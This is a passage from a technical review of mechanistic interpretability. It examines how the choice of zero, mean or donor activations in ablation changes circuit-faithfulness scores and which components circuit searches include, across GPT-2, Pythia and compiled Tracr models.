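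Tests with the same aim can differ in strictness. Restoring the circuit's heads in a corrupted run lets clean information leave those heads along connections outside the circuit. Ablating every edge outside the circuit on a clean prompt prevents this. Overwriting whole paths is even stricter, but often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Researchers must also choose a measure of performance, such as the logit difference or the share of correct answers.

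### Re-testing the indirect object circuit

Miller and colleagues kept Wang and colleagues' circuit and measure, but varied what they overwrote, what they replaced it with and how they treated token positions. Their donors were three-name sentences from the same templates, with names chosen independently of the original prompt. They computed means over 100 such sentences.

Overwriting edges instead of nodes gave substantially higher scores. When token positions were also treated separately, the median was well above 100%. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so this version of the test matches their hypothesis best. A score above 100% means that replacing the edges outside the circuit raised the logit difference overall, so the circuit leaves out something that affects the behaviour.

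Ablating at every token position, instead of treating positions separately, consistently lowered the scores.

Ablating with donor activations instead of means also lowered the faithfulness scores. The difference was statistically significant for nodes (p = 0.00001) but not for edges. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference. Switching from nodes to edges also changed the scores substantially.

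The score also rose steadily as more sentences were used to compute the mean, and Wang and colleagues had used only about seven per template. Sampling error may explain this. The average of n independently drawn donors differs from the true mean μ by an error that is typically 1/√n times the size of a single donor's deviation. With seven donors the error is still about 38% as large as with one, and with 100 it is 10%. Resample ablation is the case n = 1, so its lower scores may have the same cause as the lower scores with small reference sets. If so, the 87% would probably have been higher with more sentences.

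Two other differences had nothing to do with the replacement. Scores were higher when the giver's name came first in the opening clause, as in "John and Mary … John", than when it came second. They also depended on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the percentage. Miller and colleagues found that taking the percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave substantially higher scores. Two invented prompts show how this can happen:

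| Prompt | Intact logit difference | With complement ablated | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.5 | 140% |

Averaging the differences before dividing gives 2.5 ÷ 2.75, or 91%. Averaging each prompt's percentage gives 140%, because the percentage can be very large when the intact network barely prefers the right name. If the intact difference were 0.01 and the ablated one 2, the score would be 20,000%. Small denominators like this probably explain why some real prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

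Such outliers explain only part of the spread across prompts. Even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual prompts, and that a good average can come partly from very high scores offsetting very low ones. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average. That seems right, though differences in raw logits would be a fairer way to find the worst case than percentages with tiny denominators.

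### Two more circuits

Miller and colleagues repeated the comparison on two other published circuits. One, which Heimersheim and Janiak described in 2023, is in a small model with four attention layers and no MLP blocks. The model has to predict the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Heimersheim and Janiak had tested the circuit by overwriting nodes with donor activations. If they had overwritten edges instead, they might have trusted the circuit significantly less with donor activations and more with means.

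Treating token positions separately lowered the parameter-name circuit's score, although it raised the score of the indirect object circuit. This is probably because the parameter-name circuit does significant computation at positions that its description leaves out.

The other circuit helps Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its accuracy was 0% with donor activations, much lower than with means. When Miller and colleagues replaced everything in the model with means, accuracy was roughly 33%, as expected from guessing among three sports. When they replaced everything with donor activations, it was 0%, because the donor was always an athlete from a different sport.

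That 0% is like the result for toy component C with an opposite-answer donor. The ablated parts of the model supply evidence for a wrong sport, and the circuit has to outweigh that evidence, not just beat chance. A score therefore needs the fully ablated network as a baseline, measured with the same replacement values. (The original researchers wanted only to find where the model recalls the fact, so the low score doesn't refute them.)

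On all three circuits, donor activations gave lower faithfulness scores than mean activations when everything else stayed the same, although the difference was not always statistically significant. This difference is the part of the variation due to the replacement value. The rest comes from the choice between nodes and edges, the token positions, the order of the names and the order of averaging.

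### Copying circuits in Pythia

Makou and colleagues found the reverse order in 2026. Their copying task uses sequences of 21 tokens: five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and the first five words again. The model must predict the target word next. The donor prompt replaces the repeated five words with other random words, so there is no repetition to recognise.

In the three models with at least 410 million parameters, the circuits kept only 2.8–9.1% of the edges on average. These circuits answered correctly 88–96% of the time when all the other edges carried donor activations, but less than 0.4% of the time when those edges were set to zero. With means, accuracy was 14–68% across all five models.

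Resampling appears to be by far the gentlest method in these figures, but the three tests remove very different amounts of information from the same edges. The donor differs from the original only in the last five tokens. Earlier tokens can't receive information from later ones, so resampling leaves every activation at the first 16 positions unchanged. Zeros and means overwrite the ablated edges at all 21 positions, including the one that holds the target word. In the indirect object task, the donor's names differ from the start, which may be why donors did worse than means there. Whether resample ablation is harsher than mean ablation therefore depends on how much the donor shares with the prompt.

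Makou and colleagues also used the three methods to check whether their circuits were specialised. They had found separate circuits for prompts made of rarer words, more common words and a mixture. They added the edges unique to one circuit to the edges that all the circuits shared, and measured how much accuracy rose on the kind of prompt that circuit was found on and on the other kinds. Under resampling, accuracy rose slightly more on the circuit's own kind of prompt in every model (p ≤ 0.028). This difference wasn't significant in any model under mean ablation, and it nearly disappeared under zero ablation. They conclude that the small difference comes from resampling.

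Subtracting their average gains on other prompts from those on the same kind of prompt makes this conclusion look less secure. The results, in percentage points, are:

| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-1B | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

In the three larger models, the advantage was at least twice as large under mean ablation as under resampling. Its failure to reach statistical significance doesn't show that it disappeared. Under zero ablation, these models hardly ever answered correctly, so an advantage could not appear. The mean-ablation figures have a similar weakness, since the shared edges alone scored at most 0.5% in these models.

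In a second task, the models choose between "is" and "are". Only Pythia-410M showed a significant advantage under resampling, and that advantage wasn't significant under the other two methods. When Makou and colleagues compared the methods directly, no difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They rightly say that a result can be significant under one method and not another even when the methods don't differ significantly, and the same caution should apply to the copying task. Their broader conclusion that the circuits aren't specialised doesn't depend on this check, since under resampling the added edges helped other kinds of prompts 81–97% as much as their own.

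### Finding backup heads

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested four replacement values on a different kind of score. It measures how well a method finds the eight backup heads that take over when GPT-2 small's three main name movers are ablated. One method ranks each remaining head by how much the output changes when that head alone is ablated. The joint method measures this change with the name movers intact and again with them ablated, and ranks heads by how much the change grows. The scores below give the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance.

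| Ranking | Zero | Mean | Random donor | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablating each head alone | 0.603 | 0.753 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Growth once the name movers are ablated | 0.941 | 0.974 | 0.961 | 0.963 |

Noise ablation replaces the activation with random values that have the head's usual mean and spread. For donors and noise, the researchers drew one replacement per head and used it in both measurements, so that differences between random draws couldn't be mistaken for growth.

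Single ablation does little better than guessing with some ablation values and is moderately useful with others. The joint method works well with all four values. This may be partly because it subtracts one effect from another. If zeroing a head removes a constant that later components need, the damage appears both with and without the name movers, so most of it cancels.

The joint scores also have less room to vary because they are close to the maximum of 1. The replacement value still affects the joint method's errors, though. Using means instead of zeros cuts its shortfall from a perfect score by more than half, from 0.059 to 0.026. The shortfall for single ablation falls by a smaller proportion, from 0.397 to 0.247.

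### When zeros and means agree

Li and Subramani found much closer agreement between zero and mean ablation when they ablated the circuits themselves instead of their complements. They built each task's circuit from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. They ablated each circuit, first with zeros and then with means taken from the corrupted prompts, and recorded how far accuracy fell on each of the six tasks.

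Across 180 combinations of model and task, the accuracy drops from zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for both methods of ranking components. The average damage was also similar, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee. The necessity score is the accuracy lost beyond that for a matched random set, as a fraction of intact accuracy. It averaged 0.56 with zero ablation and 0.59 with mean ablation for one ranking method, and 0.11 and 0.14 for the other.

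Agreement was weaker for circuits made of individual neurons, where the correlations were 0.86 and 0.80. In two Llama models, some neuron circuits looked less necessary under mean ablation (0.39 and 0.36) than under zero ablation (0.48 and 0.49). Neuron circuits also looked more specific to their own task under mean ablation.

Part of the agreement may come from how much the ablations removed. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% for a typical prompt is 24 components, including at least 20 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. Few behaviours would survive the loss of that many blocks, whatever replaced them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation was just as high for the ranking method whose circuits had little more effect than random sets. Li and Subramani didn't test resampling, so their result shows only that zero and mean ablation agree.

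An experiment on arithmetic shows that ablating a few attention heads can have a large effect, but it is weaker evidence about how the choice of replacement values matters. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", followed by a new sum. After 16 examples, the model correctly added the extra one 86% of the time. When they replaced the outputs of six attention heads with those from a prompt containing ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0% and the model gave the ordinary answer every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had minimal effect.

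General damage is an unlikely explanation for such a clean switch. But the donor prompt contained examples of ordinary addition, so the replacement may have added evidence for the ordinary answer as well as removing evidence for the unusual one. Zero or mean ablation would remove the evidence for the unusual answer without adding any for the ordinary one. Ye and colleagues' result therefore supports the claim that these heads matter, but it doesn't show that another replacement would have had the same effect.

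### Does the share of the network ablated explain the difference?

Faithfulness tests overwrite most of a network, while Li and Subramani overwrote about a tenth of it. This suggests scores become more sensitive to the replacement value as researchers ablate more of the network.

The running sum in the residual stream gives some reason to expect this. Suppose a researcher ablates n components, and compare the resulting sums before any later component responds:

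sum with means − sum with zeros = μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₙ

sum with a donor − sum with means = δ₁(x′) + δ₂(x′) + … + δₙ(x′)

The length of each total grows in proportion to √n if the terms are of similar size and point in unrelated directions, and in proportion to n if they point the same way. Either way, the methods should diverge more as the ablated set grows. But the total also depends on the size of the individual terms, and a single very large μ can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

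The most useful comparison comes from Makou and colleagues, who zeroed the complements of the same circuits more leniently. They kept every edge from any component that supplied at least one edge of the circuit, so they zeroed far fewer edges. In the three larger models, accuracy was then 35–90%, compared with at most 0.5% under the strict version. The additional edges probably supplied constants, along with information from the first 16 tokens that the donors had left in place. They probably didn't supply information that the task required, because the strict circuits had scored 88–96% with donor activations on those edges. This is good evidence that zeroing more edges does more damage.

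*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (Nur'aini, Purwarianti and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for sentiment classification in Indonesian and related languages. The study found circuits containing about 12% of the heads in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and 8% in a three-billion-parameter one. It tested each circuit by ablating all the other heads and, separately, by ablating the circuit itself. With mean ablation, both tests favoured the circuits over random heads. On Indonesian, for example, ablating the larger model's circuit lowered accuracy by 54%, against 4% for random heads. With zero ablation, the scores for keeping only the circuit varied more, but ablating the circuit still did more damage on average than ablating any of the comparison sets.

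This fits the idea, since the unstable test overwrites about 90% of the heads and the stable one about 10%. However, Nur'aini and colleagues judge the two tests by different standards. A ranking can stay the same while the scores behind it change a lot, so the test that overwrites fewer heads may look more stable than it was.

Comparing results across studies gives a less tidy picture:

| Test | Share ablated | Result |
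|---|---|---|
| Copying circuits in the three larger Pythia models (Makou and colleagues) | 91–97% of edges | accuracy below 0.4% with zeros, 88–96% with donors |
| Indirect object circuit (Miller and colleagues) | at least 82% of heads | lower scores with donors than with means |
| Circuits for six tasks (Li and Subramani) | about 10% of components | average necessity 0.56 with zeros, 0.59 with means |
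| Backup heads, one at a time (*Conditional Co-Ablation*) | 0.7% of heads | ranking score 0.603 with zeros, 0.753 with means |
| Enormous entries in LLaMA2-7B (Sun and colleagues) | about 0.01% of activations in one layer | accuracy 36.75% with zeros, 68.94% with means |

The smallest ablation in the table produced one of the largest differences between zero and mean ablation, because those few activations held constants that the model needed. This is evidence that the share of activations ablated is not the main factor, since the bottom two rows would then be the least sensitive to the method. The rows also use different models, tasks and measures, so even a perfect ordering by share would have been only weak evidence that share matters most.

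The share of edges left out doesn't fully explain the differences within one study either. Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B have similar numbers of edges, and their circuits leave out similar shares of them, 88% and 91%. When those edges were set to zero, Pythia-160M's circuits scored 2–25% on other kinds of prompts, while Pythia-1B's scored at most 2%. Both intact models answer more than 90% of the prompts correctly.

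The data suggest that, in a given network, zeroing more connections makes the ablation more likely to remove constants the behaviour needs, and that the result then differs more from that of mean ablation. The share of connections ablated can't predict how large the difference will be, because a single component may supply the constant that matters most. The evidence is weaker for the difference between mean and resample ablation, because none of these studies measured it for both small and large sets on the same task. A direct test would ablate progressively larger nested sets of heads in one model and compare zero, mean and resample ablation at each size, using the same prompts and measure.

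## Whether circuit membership depends on the replacement value

Researchers use faithfulness scores to evaluate a proposed circuit, but the replacement value can also affect which components and connections they include in the circuit. In a trained network the correct circuit is unknown, so when two searches disagree, either or both may be wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore used transformers whose algorithm they already knew.

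A tool called Tracr makes such models by translating a short program into a transformer's weights, without training. One of them, X-Proportion, reads a list of letters and outputs, at each position, the share of letters so far that are "x". For the list y, x, z, x, w, the right outputs are 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers, but it uses only the MLP block in the first and the attention head in the second. The MLP block marks which letters are "x", and the attention head averages the marks up to each position.

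To do this, the head needs each letter's position in the list, which it gets through an edge directly from the input. The edge also carries the letters, but the head uses only their positions, which are the same in every list. An activation from another list therefore supplies the same positions, so resample ablation leaves the edge out of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the positions, so it keeps the edge in the circuit. If the head then spread its attention evenly over all five letters, it would output 0.4 at every position, which is correct only at the last one.

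Conmy and colleagues, who had studied the same model, describe a third possibility. They gave the corrupted inputs randomised positions, because otherwise their search missed every component that depends only on position. The same reasoning extends to means:

| Replacement | Position information the head receives | Does the circuit need the edge? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | none | yes |
| Mean for each position | correct | no |
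| Mean over all positions | the same blend everywhere | yes |
| Donor in the usual order | correct | no |
| Donor with randomised positions | wrong | yes |

Mean ablation and resample ablation thus each come down on both sides, depending on how the researcher sets them up.

### A search that seemed to fail

Conmy and colleagues used X-Proportion to test three automatic search methods. Their own method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, one edge at a time. It overwrites an edge with its activation on a corrupted prompt and permanently discards the edge if the output changes by less than a chosen threshold. The replacement value affects each decision twice, because it is used for the edge being tested and for every edge already discarded.

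Each method's score measures how well it separates the edges in a reference circuit from the rest, and a perfect score is 1. On the compiled model X-Proportion, ACDC scored 0.679 with donor activations and 1.000 with zeros. On a second compiled model, which reverses lists, it scored 0.200 with donor activations and 1.000 with zeros. ACDC therefore seems unreliable with donor activations.

Miller and colleagues found a different explanation. The reference circuits contained the edges that the models need under zero ablation, but the searches used donor activations, so a search that correctly left out the position edge was marked wrong for doing so. When they instead used the edges needed under resample ablation as the reference, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. The new reference is enough to explain the improvement for ACDC, which already worked on edges. The other two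 methods originally ablated nodes, and Miller and colleagues also adapted them to edges, so part of their improvement may come from that change.

### Searches on trained models

In trained models the advantage was reversed. The table gives Conmy and colleagues' scores for ACDC and for subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to find the components it can overwrite.

| Reference circuit | ACDC, donors | ACDC, zeros | Probing, donors | Probing, zeros |
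|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |
| Later year | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Python parameter name | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| X-Proportion (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |

(The searches on trained models used the KL divergence, and those on compiled models used the distance from the correct output. The scoring was deliberately pessimistic, so a score below 0.5 doesn't have to mean that a method did worse than guessing.)

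In all five rows, the better score belongs to the replacement that matches the one the reference circuit was based on. The researchers who described the three trained circuits had mainly used donor activations to find them, so these scores don't establish that donor activations suit trained networks and zeros suit compiled ones. Miller and colleagues warn about this way of grading search methods. The pattern isn't perfect, since ACDC did slightly better with zeros on the later-year circuit (0.491 against 0.461) when it used the task's own measure of performance instead of the KL divergence.

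The replacement value also changed the circuit found on the Python task, a comparison that doesn't rely on a reference circuit. At the same threshold, ACDC kept 98 edges with donor activations and 177 with zeros, so at least 79 edges entered the circuit only because of the zeros. The larger circuit also performed worse, with an average logit difference of −2.9, compared with 0.32 for the smaller circuit and 0.48 for the intact model.

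On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, zero ablation instead gave circuits that generally matched the model's output better. Conmy and colleagues couldn't explain this, but suggested that zeros may disable components that work against the task. They also ran the searches on networks with scrambled weights, which have no mechanism for the task. The two methods other than ACDC could still improve their scores on these networks with zero ablation, which suggests that they are somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

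The benchmark *MIB* compared replacements more systematically in 2025. It ran a fast search, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, with paired donors, means and fitted constants. It then graded all the circuits with paired donors, measuring the average distance of their faithfulness from 1 across many circuit sizes. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, this distance was 0.03 for circuits found with paired donors, 0.29 for means and 0.30 for fitted constants. Paired donors beat means in all eleven combinations of model and task. *MIB* describes this as expected, because the search with paired donors used the same replacement as the grading.

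*MIB* also tested the searches on a model trained to contain a known circuit, grading them by how well they ranked that circuit's edges above the others instead of by ablation. Scores were 0.78 with means, 0.77 with fitted constants and 0.73 with paired donors. These differences are too small to show that means are better, especially since other searches with paired donors scored anywhere from 0.28 to 0.81 on the same model. But paired donors no longer had the large advantage they had under ablation grading, so that advantage probably came mostly from using the same replacement in the search and the grading.

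More recent studies find some agreement about the most important components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) used zero ablation to study which heads Llama-3.1-8B needs for particular abilities. Ablating the top five heads for school maths lowered performance on maths problems by 41% with zeros and 36% with means, while ablating five random heads lowered it by 6%. This shows that heads chosen under one replacement can matter under another, though a search with means might still have chosen a different five. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), the first layer's MLP block ranked as the most important for factual recall in GPT-2 small whether the researchers used donors, zeros or means, although the size of the effect varied. Agreement is easier to get in this case because every later layer has access to the first block's output.

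Small circuits are more sensitive to the replacement value. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) further trained models so that fewer edges would suffice for a behaviour, and tested every circuit using activations from corrupted prompts as replacements. With mean activations instead, its circuits for the Python task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. So a circuit that works with one replacement may fail completely with another, even when a similar circuit in a related model does not.

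Circuit membership also depends on choices other than the replacement value. Li and Subramani searched for circuits with two methods that used the same corrupted prompts but estimated each component's effect differently. For the same task, only 23% of the components in either method's circuit were in both. With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%.

### When a donor flips the decision and deletion does not

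Zeros and donor activations can also lead to different conclusions about every component in a network. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais (2026) constructs networks in which replacing any single component's activation with the donor's reverses the decision, but deleting any single component by editing the weights doesn't. In the smallest such network, the sign of two components' summed outputs determines the decision. Both components output −0.5 on the original prompt and 1 on the donor prompt.

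| Run on the original prompt | Component 1 | Component 2 | Sum | Decision reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | no |
| Component 1 from the donor | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Component 1 deleted | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | no |
| Component 1 at the mean of both prompts | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | no |

The row for the mean is not in Khemais's paper but follows from the same numbers. The results for component 2 are identical. If a researcher counts a component as part of the circuit when replacing its activation reverses the decision, they will include both components if they use donor activations as replacements, and neither if they use zeros or means.

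Replacing a component's activation with a donor's changes the sum by the difference between the two activations, here 1.5, whereas deleting it changes the sum by the size of the original activation, here 0.5. Either change can be the larger one, because a component can have a large activation that hardly varies between prompts, like the position edge, or a small one that varies a lot, as here.

The disagreement in the table comes from the replacement value, although Khemais presents it as a difference between changing activations and changing weights. The weight edit removes one direction from what a component writes. Another of the paper's results shows that, on any given input, removing the same direction from the component's activation gives identical values everywhere in the network. In small trained transformers, the outputs from the two procedures differed by less than 0.00001 logits,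 which is rounding error. Since deletion amounts to writing in a zero, the weight edit also uses a replacement value.

The example is less dramatic than it sounds because it depends on the direction of the replacement and on a yes-or-no criterion. Writing one component's activation from the original prompt into the donor's run lowers the sum from 2 to 0.5, which doesn't reverse the decision. Deletion does change the sum, but not enough to reverse the decision. Circuit membership is always yes-or-no, so any search with a threshold can turn a difference in effect size into a difference in membership.

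Khemais found a milder case in a trained network. The network had to look up a key in a list, and a marker indicated whether the key appeared plainly or in a simple code. Replacing the output of the first layer's MLP block with the donor's changed the answer in 85% of 20 test pairs. When Khemais instead removed the relevant directions from the weights, the network still answered correctly 57% of the time. The block could therefore seem either decisive or helpful but dispensable, depending on which experiment someone ran.

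### Different ablations, different questions

Miller and colleagues argue that these results needn't conflict, because a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit by itself. The ablation also partly determines the task. For X-Proportion, the researcher has to decide whether working out positions is part of the task, and that decision determines whether the circuit includes the position edge.

The compiled model supports this view unusually well because everything about it is known. Two researchers could read the same program, agree about every weight and activation, and still disagree about whether the edge belongs in the circuit. Their disagreement must therefore be about what they want the circuit to explain.

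Philosophers make a similar point about contrastive explanation, the idea that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened *rather than* some alternative. In an example the philosopher Alan Garfinkel made famous, a priest asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "That's where the money is." The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton explains why he robs banks rather than other places.

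The position edge has the same ambiguity. For the list y, x, z, x, w, the model outputs 0.5 at the second letter. One of Miller and colleagues' corrupted inputs, z, w, w, y, x, gives 0 there. Position can't explain why the output is 0.5 rather than 0, because the second letter is in second place in both lists. But it helps explain why the output is 0.5 rather than 0.4, the share of "x" in the whole list, because the head has to ignore the last three letters. Resample ablation compares the output with the output for another list, while zero ablation compares it with that of a model that has no information about position. This fits Woodward's definition of the size of an effect, which always compares two values.

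*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines two explanations as incompatible only if they have the same goal and the same way of simplifying the network but describe different computations. By this definition, the two circuits for X-Proportion are compatible if the choice of ablation is part of the goal or the simplification. The paper also reports many explanations that are incompatible in this sense, in small networks where the goal and method were fixed.

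However, this answer makes it hard to criticise any ablation. By this standard, even ablating with the enormous numbers that Redwood Research dismissed would test something, though hardly anything researchers want to know. Zero ablation of a trained network may have the same problem to a lesser degree. In X-Proportion, the researcher knows that zeroing the edge removes position, but in GPT-2 small, zeroing removes an unknown mixture of constants. The researcher therefore can't say which contrast the experiment tested, except that the replacement was zero.

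### One right tool for each purpose

On a stricter view, researchers should decide what question they want to answer before they choose an ablation, and then judge whether the ablation suits that question. Toy component B supports this view. If a researcher wants to know whether B's variation carries useful information, mean ablation gives the wrong answer, even if the result correctly answers a different question.

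For some purposes, one replacement is the right choice. For example, zeros are suited to making a network smaller, and Li and Janson's fitted constant is suited to measuring how well a network could perform without a component.

On this view, the position edge is either in the circuit or not once the purpose is fixed. It belongs there if the purpose is to build a smaller model that still works, but not if it is to trace how information about the letters reaches the output. A third purpose might be to give a full account of the algorithm, which has to include position. Zero ablation would keep the edge in that circuit, but would show only that the head needs something from the edge. Randomising the positions seems a better test, because it shows that the output goes wrong when the positions are wrong.

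The same reasoning raises a doubt about one of Miller and colleagues' recommendations. They suggest zero ablation if the circuit for indirect objects should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if that mechanism should be taken for granted. Mean ablation suits its purpose, but zero ablation removes every constant, including those that keep normalisation and attention stable. The resulting circuit would mix these constants with the mechanism that makes the model output a name. Donor prompts that call for another kind of word would test for that mechanism more directly.

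The weakness of this answer is that most purposes are too vague to determine a replacement. "Find the components responsible for this behaviour", for example, is compatible with all the methods. Researchers who decide to use donors must still choose which ones, and *MIB* points out that this choice largely defines the task. If the donor replaces a name in the sentence with a random one, the model's task becomes choosing the right name over a random name, rather than simply producing the right name. Researchers can make their purpose specific enough to determine the replacement, but it then includes a choice of contrast, which makes this answer close to Miller and colleagues'.

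### Keeping only what survives

Researchers could also try to avoid choosing one replacement value by counting only results that hold under several. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls something robust if we can detect it in several independent ways. Physicists came to accept that molecules are real partly because very different experiments gave similar estimates of how many there are in a given amount of gas. Unrelated errors were unlikely to have all produced similar numbers.

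Some components matter under more than one replacement value. When Conmy and colleagues searched a small model for the circuit that continues repeated sequences, they found the same two copying heads, and the same head that supplies them with the previous token, whether they used donor activations or zeros. The five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B also mattered under two replacements. Such agreement is good evidence that a component's importance doesn't depend on the quirks of one method.

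Agreement between ablation methods is stronger evidence when the methods are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Zero and mean ablation can fail for the same reason, as with toy component B, because both may set a component to a value it never takes. Agreement between zero and resample ablation is stronger evidence because donor activations are values the component actually produces.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace spot checks with a guarantee. They call a circuit patching-robust if, for every test input x,

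‖circuit's output on x with its complement set to α − network's output on x‖ ≤ δ

for *every* set of activations α that the complement can take on inputs in a continuous region, where δ is a tolerance chosen in advance. To check this, they connect a copy of the circuit to the whole network. The network receives any input from the region and supplies the activations outside the circuit, while the copy processes x. Software for verifying neural networks then calculates a bound on the difference that covers the whole region at once, instead of trying out examples.

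Hadad and colleagues tested this on small image classifiers. Only 33–63% of the circuits they found with zeros or means met the standard, depending on the dataset. Circuits from a search that checked the guarantee at every step all met it, and they weren't much larger. For handwritten digits they were smaller, averaging 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 for zeros and 19.2 for means. But the search took much longer. For a set of small colour photographs, each search took about 90 minutes instead of a fraction of a second, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

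All the activations in α come from the same input, so the guarantee covers shared donors but not separate ones. It covers zeros or means only if the complement takes those values on some input in the region. The guarantee is best understood as a much stronger form of resample ablation. In a model like X-Proportion, where position never varies, a circuit could pass such a test without the position edge.

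The word "survive" in this third answer is ambiguous. If a researcher keeps only the edges that the model needs under all the replacements, the position edge drops out, because the model doesn't need it with ordinary donors. But the resulting circuit fails when everything outside it is zero. If the researcher instead wants a circuit that works under all the replacements, the edge has to stay. Requiring robustness therefore doesn't settle whether the edge belongs in the circuit.

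Keeping only the components that pass the test under both donors and zeros can leave an empty circuit. In Khemais's example, no component passes both, even though two components produce the entire decision. Requiring a circuit to work under every replacement can instead make it too large to explain much. *Circuit Condensation* reports that circuits in ordinary models that withstand other replacements generally keep most of the network. Hadad and colleagues' certified circuits avoided this problem, but they had to withstand a narrower range of replacements.

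Makou and colleagues address a related problem, variation between repeated searches, by keeping only the edges that most searches select. Researchers could do the same across replacements and report how often each edge appears, which would be more informative than a single list. However, the majority would depend on which replacements they included. Three kinds of donor and one zero ablation would exclude the position edge, while zeros, randomised positions and an overall mean would include it.

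Robustness seems more useful for testing claims about what a component does than for deciding whether it belongs to the circuit. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement. But the claim that the edge gives the head information about where each letter is, and that this information doesn't vary between lists, correctly predicts the result of every replacement in the table for X-Proportion, including those that lead to different conclusions about membership.
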